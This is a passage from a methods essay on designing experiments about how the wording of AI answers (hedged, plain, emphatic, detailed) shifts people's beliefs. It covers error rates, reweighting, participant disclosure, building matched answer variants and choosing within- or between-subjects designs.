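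Both groups seem to have done better than people who saw only the answer (60.4% and 54.2%, d′ = 0.16). But each group had only 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers. The two-sided explanation widened the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by 14.6 points, with a rough 95% interval from −5 to 34. The explanation may well have helped, but the experiment is too small to be sure, let alone to rank the formats.

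### Four ways to handle correctness

Researchers have roughly four options, which estimate different things:

| Choice | What it estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make every answer correct | Influence of framing on belief in right answers | Gives no information about wrong answers |
| Cross correctness with framing | Influence on right and wrong answers separately | Needs wrong answers, often artificial and unusually frequent |
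| Show natural answers and score them afterwards | Influence at the model's own accuracy | Scoring is slow and wrong answers may be scarce |
| Use opinions with no correct answer | Movement towards the side the AI takes | Cannot show whether people were right to move |

Wu and colleagues made every factual answer correct so that accuracy wouldn't affect their comparison of detail and confidence. This is efficient because nobody has to write wrong answers and every trial contributes to the same comparison. But it also makes agreement with the AI identical to accuracy, so a participant who accepts every answer without reading it gets a perfect score. If Kim and colleagues had done the same, they would have found that sources raised agreement by 6.2 points but missed the 10-point fall in agreement when answers were wrong.

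Opinion tasks have no right answer, so the researcher doesn't have to control the AI's accuracy. They suit a study of whether an AI's tone can change people's views on a contested policy, for example. But the researcher can't calculate over-reliance, RAIR, RSR or d′ without a right answer. Opinion tasks also need more material. Wu and colleagues prepared twelve AI responses for every opinion, six for each side, compared with six for every factual claim.

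A model's natural answers are the most realistic, but a good model makes so few mistakes that it is hard to measure how people respond to them. Suppose 300 participants each read 10 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time, with half of the answers in each of two framings. Only 150 of the 3,000 answers are wrong, or 75 per framing. If people accept about half of the wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of framing on acceptance is roughly plus or minus 16 percentage points. For the right answers, if people accept around 80%, the interval is about plus or minus 3 points.

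Kim and colleagues ran into this scarcity in a smaller study before their main experiment. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely on 48 tasks and compared its first responses with the known answers. It was right in 34 tasks, wrong in 13, and gave no answer in one. Participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of the 34 tasks it got right and 9 of the 13 it got wrong. The second figure is 69%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%. The researchers used this study to find features worth testing, and it was too small to support much more than that.

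Scoring answers for correctness is also hard when participants write their own questions. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a live chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The researchers recorded the questions, the answers and whether people checked the citations, but they don't report scoring the answers for correctness.

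This omission does limited damage because the software randomly assigned each participant a number of citations and generated each answer's text before adding them. Citations therefore couldn't change the accuracy of the answer they accompanied. They might have changed what people asked next, and so the accuracy of later answers, which scoring would have revealed. The larger loss is that nobody can tell whether citations increased trust in right answers, wrong answers or both, which matters a lot for deciding whether the extra trust was a good thing.

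The invented study of hedged, plain and emphatic answers already uses each wording for both correct and incorrect answers, which is the best choice for a question about wrong answers. Each of its 12 claims should have a correct and an incorrect version, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so that the correct and incorrect answers cover the same topics.

### Why a 50% error rate differs from ordinary use

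If every participant in the invented study sees two claims in each of the six conditions, half of the AI's answers will be wrong. Kim and colleagues also made half of the answers wrong, as did Palod and colleagues. An even split gives the most precise comparison between right and wrong answers for a given number of trials. Palod and colleagues add that when an AI is nearly always right, people who accept every answer do well, and all explanations look good.

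Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% accuracy in their experiment was already well below that of the best systems at the time, and a strong current model makes far fewer mistakes on ordinary factual questions. On a question with two possible answers, an AI that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. A participant who knew this would have no reason to follow its answer, unless an explanation or a source was convincing in itself. Following an AI that is right 95% of the time would usually be sensible. Participants who don't know the error rate probably rely on their experience with other chatbots, so the experiment tests reasonable habits on an AI that is wrong unusually often.

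Reweighting corrects part of this difference. The researcher estimates the effect of a framing separately for right and wrong answers, chooses a realistic accuracy p, and calculates

Average effect = p × effect for right answers + (1 − p) × effect for wrong answers

The value of p should come from testing the model on the kinds of questions its users ask. If nobody has run such a test, a range of values reflects the uncertainty better than a single guess.

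The choice can change which framing looks best. Kim and colleagues also report the share of questions that participants answered correctly, which works out as follows for an AI that is right 50% or 90% of the time:

| Theta's response | Participants correct, AI 50% accurate | Participants correct, AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer with sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
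| Answer with explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer with both | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When 50% of the AI's answers are correct, sources alone produce the best results, and explanations alone add only about 3 points compared with bare answers. When 90% are correct, explanations alone add more than 9 points, and sources and explanations together produce the best results. Explanations encourage people to accept answers, which mostly helps when most answers are right. A product designer who relied on the unweighted figures might leave out the explanations and make users less accurate.

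Measures of misplaced trust are even more sensitive to the mix. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong. In terms of H, F and p,

False trust = (1 − p) × F ÷ [(1 − p) × F + p × H]

Among the AI answers that participants agreed with, 47.3% were wrong when participants saw only the answer. If participants agreed with correct and wrong answers at the same rates (H and F) but the AI were right 90% of the time, that share would be 9.1%. With the two-sided explanation, it would fall from 40.9% to 7.1%. The advantage of the two-sided explanation would shrink from 6.4 percentage points to about 2, only because the AI was right more often.

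In the invented results, correct answers moved people 12 points when hedged and 16 when plain, while incorrect answers moved them 4 points when hedged and 12 when plain. If p is the proportion of answers that are correct, the average movement towards the truth is 12p − 4(1 − p) for hedged answers and 16p − 12(1 − p) for plain ones. When half of the answers are correct, hedged answers move people further towards the truth, by 4 points compared with 2. At 90% accuracy, plain answers do better, with 13.2 points compared with 10.4. The two are equal when two thirds of the answers are correct. It would be fair to conclude from the experiment that hedging protects people, but that doesn't mean an accurate chatbot should hedge every answer.

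Reweighted effects also need their own intervals. If SE(right) and SE(wrong) are the standard errors of the two effects, and the estimates are independent, the standard error of the average is

√[p² × SE(right)² + (1 − p)² × SE(wrong)²]

If we treat all of Kim and colleagues' responses as independent, which is a simplification, the standard errors for sources without explanations are about 3.7 and 3.6 points. The average effect on agreement is then +4.6 points at 90% accuracy, with an interval from about −2 to 11, and −1.9 points at 50% accuracy, with an interval from about −7 to 3. Neither average is clearly different from zero, although the difference between the effects of right and wrong answers is.

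A more basic limitation is that reweighting assumes people would respond to right answers and to wrong answers as they did in the experiment, even if the AI made fewer mistakes. They might not, because noticing an error can lower trust in later answers. Kim and colleagues didn't tell participants whether answers were correct, which probably weakened this effect, but participants could still spot mistakes themselves.

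The wrong answers may also be unrepresentative. Three of the 12 incorrect explanations in Kim and colleagues' materials contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. Agreement was 69.7% when an incorrect explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so the three questions may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the kind of error matters. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes that readers can catch this way. Its wrong answers may also rest on bad sources, whereas Theta's came with good ones, and bad sources would probably protect readers much less.

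A researcher can test the assumption by adding correct answers that don't enter the main comparison. With 6 wrong answers among 12, the AI in the invented study is 50% accurate. Adding 12 correct answers raises this to 75% but doubles the length of the session. Reaching 90% would take 60 trials, which is too many for most online participants. The researcher could instead keep 12 trials and make only 3 answers wrong, one for each wording, but would then need about twice as many participants to measure the effect on wrong answers equally well. A reasonable compromise is to run the main study with 6 wrong answers among 12 and give a random subset of participants the 24-trial session. If hedging has a similar effect in both groups, reweighting is easier to defend.

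### What to tell participants

Researchers who deliberately show people wrong answers have to decide what to disclose and when. In *Experimental methods* (2026), a review of the customs of experimental economics, Gneezy distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false. Deception means leading someone to believe something one thinks is untrue, which is possible without lying. For example, a 58-year-old man who tells a stranger that he is closer to 50 than to 40 is telling the truth, but the stranger may well conclude that he is in his late forties.

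Under these definitions, withholding an AI's error rate is not a lie, but it may be deceptive if the researcher expects participants to assume that the AI is reliable. Telling them that an AI with a 50% error rate is "highly accurate" would be a lie. What Kim and colleagues told participants about their AI, Theta, falls between these two cases. They described it as a prototype that used similar technology to ChatGPT and was connected to the internet. Real AI systems had written nearly all of its responses, but Theta didn't exist, and the comparison with ChatGPT probably led people to expect it to be right more than half the time.

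Academic fields disagree about how much deception is acceptable. Experimental economists generally forbid false statements but allow researchers to withhold information, and some of their journals reject any paper that involves deception. Psychologists permit deception, but Gneezy reports that the American Psychological Association requires that no effective alternative without it is feasible. Researchers must also explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data. Gneezy suggests a compromise for online experiments that would forbid outright lies but let researchers mislead participants in milder ways.

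Some of the reasons for strictness are practical. Gneezy describes an experiment by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), who deceived some participants, told them so afterwards, and invited everyone to a later study. Fewer of the deceived participants came back, and many of those who did behaved differently. A review by Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) also found that people who have been deceived become suspicious, though it found little evidence of wider damage to a laboratory's reputation. Online participants join many studies by different teams, so one team's deception can easily affect another's results.

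For the invented study, a truthful warning is better than no warning. The instructions could read "An AI system wrote these answers, and some of them are wrong." Gneezy cites a precedent from Eckel and Wilson (2007), who needed participants to play against both real and simulated partners and so told everyone that some partners would be simulated. A warning like this may reduce the influence of every answer, but it doesn't bias the comparison between wordings because everyone reads it. It also resembles the notices that many chatbots display.

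Telling participants the exact error rate would be even more transparent, but it changes what the experiment measures. Participants who know that half of the answers are wrong may focus on finding errors, so the results would generalize poorly to people who use a chatbot without knowing how often it fails. To test whether disclosure itself helps, researchers should randomize whether participants are told the error rate, and any rate they give should be true.

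A warning beforehand doesn't correct the false beliefs that the experiment creates. Kim and colleagues showed participants a total of 1,232 wrong answers, and the participants agreed with about 940. Afterwards, the researchers reminded them that some responses might have contained inaccurate information. Participants couldn't tell from this reminder which answers to disregard, and it could even make them doubt the correct ones.

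A proper debriefing would list every claim the participant saw, what the AI answered, the correct answer and a reliable source. Software can easily generate this list because it already has a record of which version each participant read. People who leave halfway through should get it too, for instance through a message on the recruitment website. The researcher should also choose claims that do little harm if someone never reads the correction, such as claims about the length of the Danube rather than the dose of a medicine.

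## Writing answers that differ only in framing

Ideally, the three wordings of each answer in the invented study would differ only in how sure the AI sounds. But editing one feature of a text usually changes others too, and each unintended change is a possible confound.

### Choosing the claims

Wu and colleagues took their factual claims from a dataset of real search queries. They checked by hand that each claim was up to date, unambiguous and not necessarily common knowledge. For the opinion task, they chose statements that made sense without context and that people could reasonably support or oppose, so the AI could argue naturally for either side.

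A pilot study shows how much people already know. Kim and colleagues used theirs to find questions that most people get wrong, so participants were likely to need the AI's help. But if far fewer than half of people answer a two-choice question correctly, many of them must believe something false rather than be guessing, so they already agree with the AI's wrong answer before they see it.

For the invented study, it would be better to use claims that 40% to 60% of pilot participants judge correctly, so that right and wrong AI answers can shift a similar number of people. With 50 pilot participants, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a few unsuitable claims will still be included.

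### Building every version from one base text

Before writing any answers, the researcher should record each claim's verdict, along with every fact and source that the answer may contain. The researcher can then write all the versions from one base text.

Wu and colleagues worked in three steps. They first gave a language model only the claim, and it produced a short answer in a neutral tone, which became the low-detail, medium-confidence version. They then gave this answer back to the model with additional facts to produce the high-detail version. Finally, they had the model add hedging or emphatic phrases to both versions without changing the content. The six conditions had these features:

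| Condition | Citations | Key facts | Statistics | Hedges | Emphatic phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low detail, low confidence | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | Yes | No |
| Low detail, medium confidence | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | No | No |
| Low detail, high confidence | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | No | Yes |
| High detail, low confidence | 2+ | 2+ | 2+ | Yes | No |
| High detail, medium confidence | 2+ | 2+ | 2+ | No | No |
| High detail, high confidence | 2+ | 2+ | 2+ | No | Yes |

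One weakness of this procedure is that the model rewrote the low- and high-confidence answers one more time than the medium-confidence ones. An extra rewrite can make a text clumsier or smoother, which might partly explain why the medium-confidence answers shifted beliefs the most. The comparison between low and high confidence doesn't have this problem.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a remedy for a similar problem. They wanted to measure how much a single attribute, such as a positive tone, affected the scores given by reward models, which are programs that score AI answers. When they had a language model change the tone of a text, it also corrected typos. They therefore had the model rewrite the result again to restore the original tone, and compared the two rewrites, so that typos were corrected in both. The method assumes that the side effects are the same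 in both directions, and it would fail if the model added words whenever it hedged and removed them whenever it didn't. In an experiment like Wu and colleagues', the simplest version of this remedy is to have the model reword the neutral answers too.

The answers in the invented study are so short that the researcher can write them by hand:

| Wording | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but the Mekong is probably longer. | I'm not sure, but the Danube is probably longer. |
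| Plain | Of these two rivers, the Mekong is the longer. | Of these two rivers, the Danube is the longer. |
| Emphatic | Without a doubt, the Mekong is the longer river. | Without a doubt, the Danube is the longer river. |

Every answer has nine words, and the correct and incorrect versions differ only in the name of the river. If the answers also gave the rivers' lengths, the incorrect ones would need false figures to avoid contradicting themselves, and "I'm not sure" would sound odd next to two exact figures that settle the question.

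If all the hedged answers began with "I'm not sure, but", the results might only apply to that phrase. *Compared to What?* (2026) discusses this problem in tests of language models, where a small edit to a prompt can change several things at once. One of its remedies is to vary the wording and show that the effect remains stable. The researcher could therefore use three or four hedges across the 12 claims, but the hedges need to mean the same thing. Wu and colleagues' hedges included "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which some readers might take as a refusal to answer.

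### What changes when a model rewrites an answer

Longer answers are too much work to write by hand in six versions, so researchers usually have a language model write them. Length is the easiest unintended difference to notice between the versions. When Kim and colleagues first asked ChatGPT their questions, the responses ranged from 48 to 213 words, and some used lists while others were plain paragraphs. The researchers then asked for a single paragraph of at most 180 words.

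Telling a model to match the original's length helps but doesn't guarantee a match. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, had a model rewrite 80 passages and told it to stay within 15% of the original length. The median rewrite was 99.1% as long as its original, but 16 of the 80 fell outside the 15% limit. Length alone can affect people's judgement. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

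Rewriting can also change how certain a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed more or less certainty than the original. Adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty reduced the average share from 50.6% to 40.1%. The distortion increased when the models always chose the most likely next word, a setting that makes output more repeatable. A researcher who has a model add detail to an answer could therefore accidentally change how certain the answer sounds and attribute the effect of that change to the detail.

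A model's rewrite can change the verdict. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model told to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it deleted "perhaps". The model had also received an expert's feedback on the essay, which may have led it to change more than the grammar.

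References to authority are another likely side effect. Some of the models in Belem and colleagues' study started sentences with phrases like "Researchers have" when they rewrote findings as news. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers they analysed, but web addresses in only 1.33%. An emphatic version that adds "studies show" therefore gains something like a source, even if it contains no links.

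Explanations for wrong answers can contradict themselves more often than explanations for right ones. In Kim and colleagues' materials, three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contradicted themselves, compared with none of the 12 for correct answers. One of the three claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. If three contradictions fell at random among the 24 explanations, all three would land on the incorrect side about 11% of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence. But the pattern is to be expected, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to defend false answers, and it sometimes did so with true facts.

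Participants agreed with 79.1% of the correct answers that came with explanations and 79.9% of the incorrect ones, but the second figure rises to 83.3% when answers with contradictory explanations are excluded. An experiment on how people respond to realistic errors should probably keep such contradictions and record them. If the researcher wants correct and incorrect answers to be equally coherent, they need to remove the contradictions.

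### Is extra detail framing or evidence?

There is a good argument that detail is evidence rather than framing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 75% chance that the AI is right about the Mekong, which means odds of 3 to 1. The AI then adds a citation to an atlas, and the reader thinks such a citation is twice as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one. The odds should rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%. The reader has a good reason for this 11-point increase, so it would be misleading to attribute it to presentation.

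The counterargument is that the AI's verdict stays the same, and a chatbot's designer still has to decide how much supporting material to show. The experiment measures the effects of that decision, whatever the reason for them. Readers also rarely check the details, and some may find a longer answer more impressive.

Both views are reasonable, and they answer different questions. If framing means everything about an answer except its verdict, then detail counts as framing. But a researcher who finds an effect of detail, as Wu and colleagues did, can't conclude that people responded to style rather than substance. To separate the two, an experiment could compare four versions of each answer:

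- the short answer
- the same answer in more words, with no new facts
- the answer with relevant facts, such as the published lengths of the rivers
- the answer with equally long but irrelevant facts, such as the countries the rivers flow through

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of length, and comparing the last two shows the effect of relevant evidence.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) shows how easily a change in framing can become a change in content. The study compared several ways of handling the parts of an AI answer that were probably false. Two versions highlighted parts of the answer but left the text alone. Another deleted the doubtful parts, and another made them vaguer, for example by changing a move to "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s". The 148 participants trusted the AI more when it deleted the doubtful parts or made them vaguer. But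 those versions also contained fewer false statements, so participants may have been responding to the better content.

Even hedging changes an answer's content as well as its style, since "probably longer" is a weaker claim than "longer". An AI that hedges when it is unsure gives its users useful information. In the invented study, the researcher assigns the hedges at random, so they are unrelated to whether an answer is correct. Participants don't know this, so it would be quite rational for them to be influenced less by a hedged answer.

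### Checking the variants

No single check catches all of these problems:

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting features | Extra or missing hedges, facts, statistics and citations | A changed fact that leaves the count the same |
| Comparing lengths | Versions that are longer or shorter than the others | Differences in content at the same length |
| Comparing facts line by line | Added, lost or altered facts, and contradictions | Differences in tone |
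| Blind rating | Whether readers hear the intended difference | Small differences, if there are few raters |
| Stance check | Answers whose verdict readers misunderstand | Changes that leave the verdict clear |
| Manipulation check | Whether participants noticed the framing | Other differences that came with it |

Software can do the counting, but a person should check the results. When Biswas and Lin reviewed a small sample of the answers that their word list had flagged as appealing to authority, only about two thirds actually appealed to authority.

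A language model used to compare the facts in two answers can miss changes in meaning. Kaliutau tested this by changing one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "some" to "all" or from "roughly" to "exactly". Four AI judges then had to decide whether the meaning was still the same. Overall, they wrongly approved 16% of the passages when nothing else had changed. When another model had also reworded the rest of the passage, they approved 54%, even though the altered sentence was identical in both versions. One judge flagged the change from "often" to "always" but still approved the passage, calling the shift minor.

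A short checklist of things to compare, including negation, frequency and causal claims, reduced wrong approvals to 6%. Nearly all the remaining wrong approvals came from Gemma, the model that had written the rewrites. Gemma was also the most lenient judge of the passages with only one change, so this may not be favouritism, but using different models for writing and checking would be sensible. Kaliutau didn't test how often judges using the checklist reject good rewrites. The checklist also covers certainty, so a researcher studying hedging would have to tell the judge to ignore the intended change.

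For blind rating, people compare two versions without knowing which is which. Belem and colleagues had 129 people do this with pairs of texts labelled A and B, in random order, and asked which sounded more certain. The raters' agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we treat this roughly as the reliability r of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

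Reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Ten raters would reach 2.5 ÷ 3.25 = 0.77, and twenty would reach 0.87. Fewer might be enough here, because the contrast between "I'm not sure" and "Without a doubt" is much plainer than most of the differences in that study. Twenty ratings for each of the 72 answers makes 1,440 ratings, or 24 each from 60 people. An AI could do some of the rating, but *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends against using AI ratings of experimental materials unless the researcher has validated them against human ones.

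The raters can also judge whether the answers are clear, polite or well informed. If emphatic answers seem better informed, this might be how emphasis influences people, so removing the difference could remove part of the effect. A difference in clarity is more likely to be a flaw in the writing.

In the pilot study, the researcher can include a stance check, which asks readers which side the AI took, and rewrite confusing answers before the main experiment. Wu and colleagues' factual answers may have been harder to interpret than necessary, because the AI answered a related question and didn't say whether the claim was true. For a claim about the 2016 Olympics, for example, it named the host city, and participants had to work out whether the claim was correct. But misreadings were just as common in the opinion task, where the AI commented on the statement directly, so indirect answers can't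 fully explain them.

A manipulation check is most useful when a framing seems to have no effect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), an AI adapted either its style or its arguments to each participant while discussing three stocks. Participants noticed both kinds of personalisation, but only the personalised arguments reliably changed how they ranked the stocks. A failure to notice the style therefore probably doesn't explain why it had no detectable effect. In the invented study, asking after every trial how confident the AI sounded would draw attention to the wording, so the researcher should ask the pilot participants instead, or ask once at the end.

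### Fixed answers or live conversation

These checks require answers that are fixed before the experiment starts. With fixed answers, everyone in a condition reads the same text for a given claim, and other researchers can repeat the experiment with the same materials. A live AI can give different answers to the same question. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, participants used ChatGPT freely, and it told one of them that Tesla's first car came out in 2008 but later changed the year to 2006. The researchers used fixed answers in their main experiment partly because a live AI might make different mistakes with different people.

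The drawback is that participants can't reply, and real users often do. Biswas and Lin examined about 369,000 exchanges in which a user responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. Hedged answers were slightly more likely to lead to such replies, but the data are observational, so the hedging may not be the cause.

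Fixed answers can also be less realistic in some conditions than in others. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question but never showed a reply. After a correct answer with no explanation or sources, 71.4% wanted to ask something, compared with 12.7% when the answer had both. In ordinary use, many people who received the answer without an explanation would have asked for one and got it. The experiment may therefore overstate the effect of including an explanation in the first answer.

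Follow-up questions may not change many final answers, though. In the preliminary study, participants attempted the same tasks a second time and were encouraged to question ChatGPT further. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. The sample was small, and people may have been reluctant to abandon an answer they had already given.

Several recent experiments have tried to keep some control over a live conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used the loosest control, instructing the AI to defend a given answer in messages of at most 300 characters. The AI could choose its own arguments and even lie, so two participants with the same question might have read different factual claims. Rahman and colleagues also fixed the evidence and the order of the arguments.

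In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had an AI argue against an expert recommendation about flood defences in a fictional city, using the same pre-written arguments with all 407 participants. A template set the structure of each answer, and the researchers chose settings that reduced random variation. They found that the neutral, unpersonalised AI was the most persuasive. However, the framings differed in several ways. The warm answers added greetings, praise and emojis, while the personalised ones added a sentence about the participant's background and analogies drawn from it.

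Live and fixed experiments also estimate different effects. In a live conversation, a user who gets a hedged first answer may ask more questions and receive more facts. If the researcher assigned the hedging at random, those extra facts don't bias the comparison, because they are a consequence of the hedging. The live experiment then measures the effect of instructing a chatbot to hedge throughout a conversation, including everything that follows from it, while an experiment with fixed answers measures the effect of the hedged text alone.

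The invented study is about the wording itself, so it should use fixed answers. If hedging reduces the influence of wrong answers, a smaller live experiment could test whether it still does when people can ask the AI questions. The researcher would need to save every conversation and check whether the AI kept to its assigned verdict and wording, and how many facts it added. Both experiments also need a record of every prompt, model version and setting, as *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recommends. This is especially important for the live experiment, because the company may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time someone tries to repeat the experiment.

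## Deciding whether each participant sees one condition or all of them

The researcher has to decide who reads which of the 72 answers. Showing everyone all six kinds of answer (a within-subjects design) makes the comparisons far more precise than showing each person only one kind (a between-subjects design), but it can change how people react to each answer.

### Where the gain in precision comes from

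Suppose the study has only two conditions, hedged and plain, and N participants. The outcome is belief shift, and σ² is its variance in each condition. If each participant makes one judgement in one condition, each condition has N/2 people, and its average has a variance of σ² ÷ (N/2) = 2σ²/N. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the variance of the difference is

Between subjects: 4σ²/N

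If each participant instead makes one judgement in each condition, the researcher averages N individual differences. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's two judgements. One difference has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the variance of the average is

Within subjects: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

Dividing the second variance by the first gives (1 − ρ)/2. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the rule that a within-subjects design needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many participants as a between-subjects design.

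| ρ | Ratio of variances | Participants needed to match 400 in a between-subjects design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 40 |

Real correlations are often at the lower end of this range. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, calculated a measure close to ρ for 30 outcomes from published studies, mostly in political science. The median was 0.27, and the middle 80% ran from 0.04 to 0.54. At a correlation of 0.27, a within-subjects design needs 146 people to match a between-subjects design with 400.

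When ρ is zero, the whole gain comes from collecting twice as many judgements. But experiments on AI answers usually ask everyone for several judgements whatever the design. If each participant judges k claims, either all in one condition or half in each, the ratio becomes

(1 − ρ) ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two of a person's judgements. (This ignores differences between claims.) With no correlation, the two designs are now equally precise. With 12 claims and a correlation of 0.27, the ratio is 0.73 ÷ 3.97 = 0.18, so the between-subjects design needs more than five times as many people.

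Having each person judge more claims helps a between-subjects design less than a within-subjects one, because it averages out the noise in each person's judgements but not the differences between the people in the two groups. *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger, 2014) reports this pattern in simulations of experiments on whether people work harder for generous pay. When the data had little noise, the between-subjects design needed about 4 times as many people as the within-subjects design with two rounds per person, and about 12 times as many with six.

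Extra trials cost money, though usually less than extra people. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* (Diaz and Rossiter, 2025) gives the example of a five-minute online study with 1,000 people, which cost about $1,333. Adding a minute raised the price to $1,600, so the original budget would pay for only 833 people. If each person makes a second judgement in that minute and ρ is 0.27, the within-subjects variance is 1.46σ²/833, which is still only 44% of the between-subjects variance of 4σ²/1,000.

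### Which individual differences cancel

Some people move a long way after almost any AI answer, and others barely move. Suppose one participant moves 30 points after a plain answer and 24 after a hedged one, while another moves 6 and 0. Hedging reduces the AI's influence by 6 points for both. But if the first participant saw only the hedged answer and the second saw only the plain one, hedging would appear to increase influence by 18 points. When each participant sees both answers, subtracting one of their scores from the other removes this stable difference between people.

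List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, illustrates the same thing with data from a study of discrimination among sports card dealers. Male and female buyers approached the same dealers, and six of the dealers asked these prices:

| Dealer | Price asked of a man | Price asked of a woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105 | $125 | $20 |
| 2 | $95 | $120 | $25 |
| 3 | $120 | $115 | −$5 |
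| 4 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 5 | $110 | $130 | $20 |
| 6 | $130 | $130 | $0 |

A woman was the first to approach dealers 1, 3 and 4, and a man was the first to approach the others. A between-subjects study would have only the first price from each dealer. The average difference between the men's and women's prices would then be $1.67, with a standard error of about $12.50. With all twelve prices, the difference is $10, with a standard error of about $5.30. Dealer 6 asked everyone for $130, which raises the men's average in the first comparison but cancels out in the second because the man and the woman got the same price.

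Differences in the effect itself don't cancel. Dealer 2 asked the woman for much more than the man, and dealer 3 asked her for slightly less. List considers it a major advantage of within-subjects designs that they show whom a treatment affects as well as its average effect. In an experiment on AI answers, though, one hedged and one plain trial reveal little about any individual, because the two trials use different claims and the participant may just have known more about one of them.

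A between-subjects study can also remove some stable differences between people by asking for a rating before the AI answer and subtracting it from the final rating, as belief shift does. But Data Colada, a blog about research methods, notes that subtraction improves precision only if the two ratings correlate above 0.5. Below that, the first rating adds more noise than it removes. Because belief shift already removes some of these differences, it may have a lower ρ across conditions than the final ratings do, so the researcher should estimate ρ from pilot data on the outcome the study will use.

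### How seeing every condition changes people's responses

People who see several conditions can compare them. List describes an experiment by Gneezy (2005) in which participants judged a car salesman whose lie about a car's condition cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of those who read only about the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read about both. The $250 lie apparently seemed less serious next to the $1,000 one. At most 50 people saw the $250 lie in each design, so the 95% interval for the 18-point gap is, at its narrowest, about 1 to 35 points.

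An AI's wording could produce a similar contrast. "I'm not sure, but the Mekong is probably longer" may sound like ordinary caution on its own but like a warning after three answers that began "Without a doubt". Hedging would then reduce the AI's influence more than it would for someone who had not seen the emphatic answers.

Repetition also draws attention to whatever changes. If two answers differ only in their first few words, participants may read those words more closely than usual. They may also guess that the study is about hedging and respond as they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. According to List, when economists vary prices, people who see several prices nearly always respond more strongly to the changes than separate groups who each see one price.

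Participants' desire to be consistent could instead make within-subjects effects smaller. In *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, McDonald and Hanmer (2023) tested the hypothesis that this happens because people stick to opinions they have already stated. With one bias enlarging effects and another shrinking them, a researcher can't safely assume that the within-subjects estimate is too high or too low.

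Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental Methods: Between-Subject and Within-Subject Design*, compared examples from economics and psychology and found that the two designs sometimes give the same results and sometimes don't. They recommend choosing a design to suit the question and the practical circumstances.

The researcher can make the contrast less obvious. Among within-subjects designs, List prefers what he calls "stealth" designs, in which participants don't notice the treatment. The card dealers, for example, didn't know they were in a study. Online participants do know, but they needn't know which feature is being tested. To make that feature harder to spot, the researcher can use a different claim on every trial, phrase each level of confidence in several ways, randomize the order and vary other features at the same time. At the end, the researcher can ask participants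 what they think the study was about. If few mention the AI's confidence, demand effects are less of a worry, although a contrast can influence people who never notice it.

### Which effect matters to real users

Greenwald (1976) pointed out in *Within-Subjects Designs* that seeing only one treatment is also a context. It would therefore be wrong to treat the between-subjects result as the truth and any departure from it as bias. The better design has the context that most resembles the situation the researcher wants to learn about.

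Many chatbots hedge some answers and not others. Their users see both kinds, often within minutes, and may reasonably infer that a hedged answer is less reliable than an unhedged one. In a study of such a chatbot, this contrast is part of the effect, and a within-subjects design includes it because each participant sees both kinds of answer.

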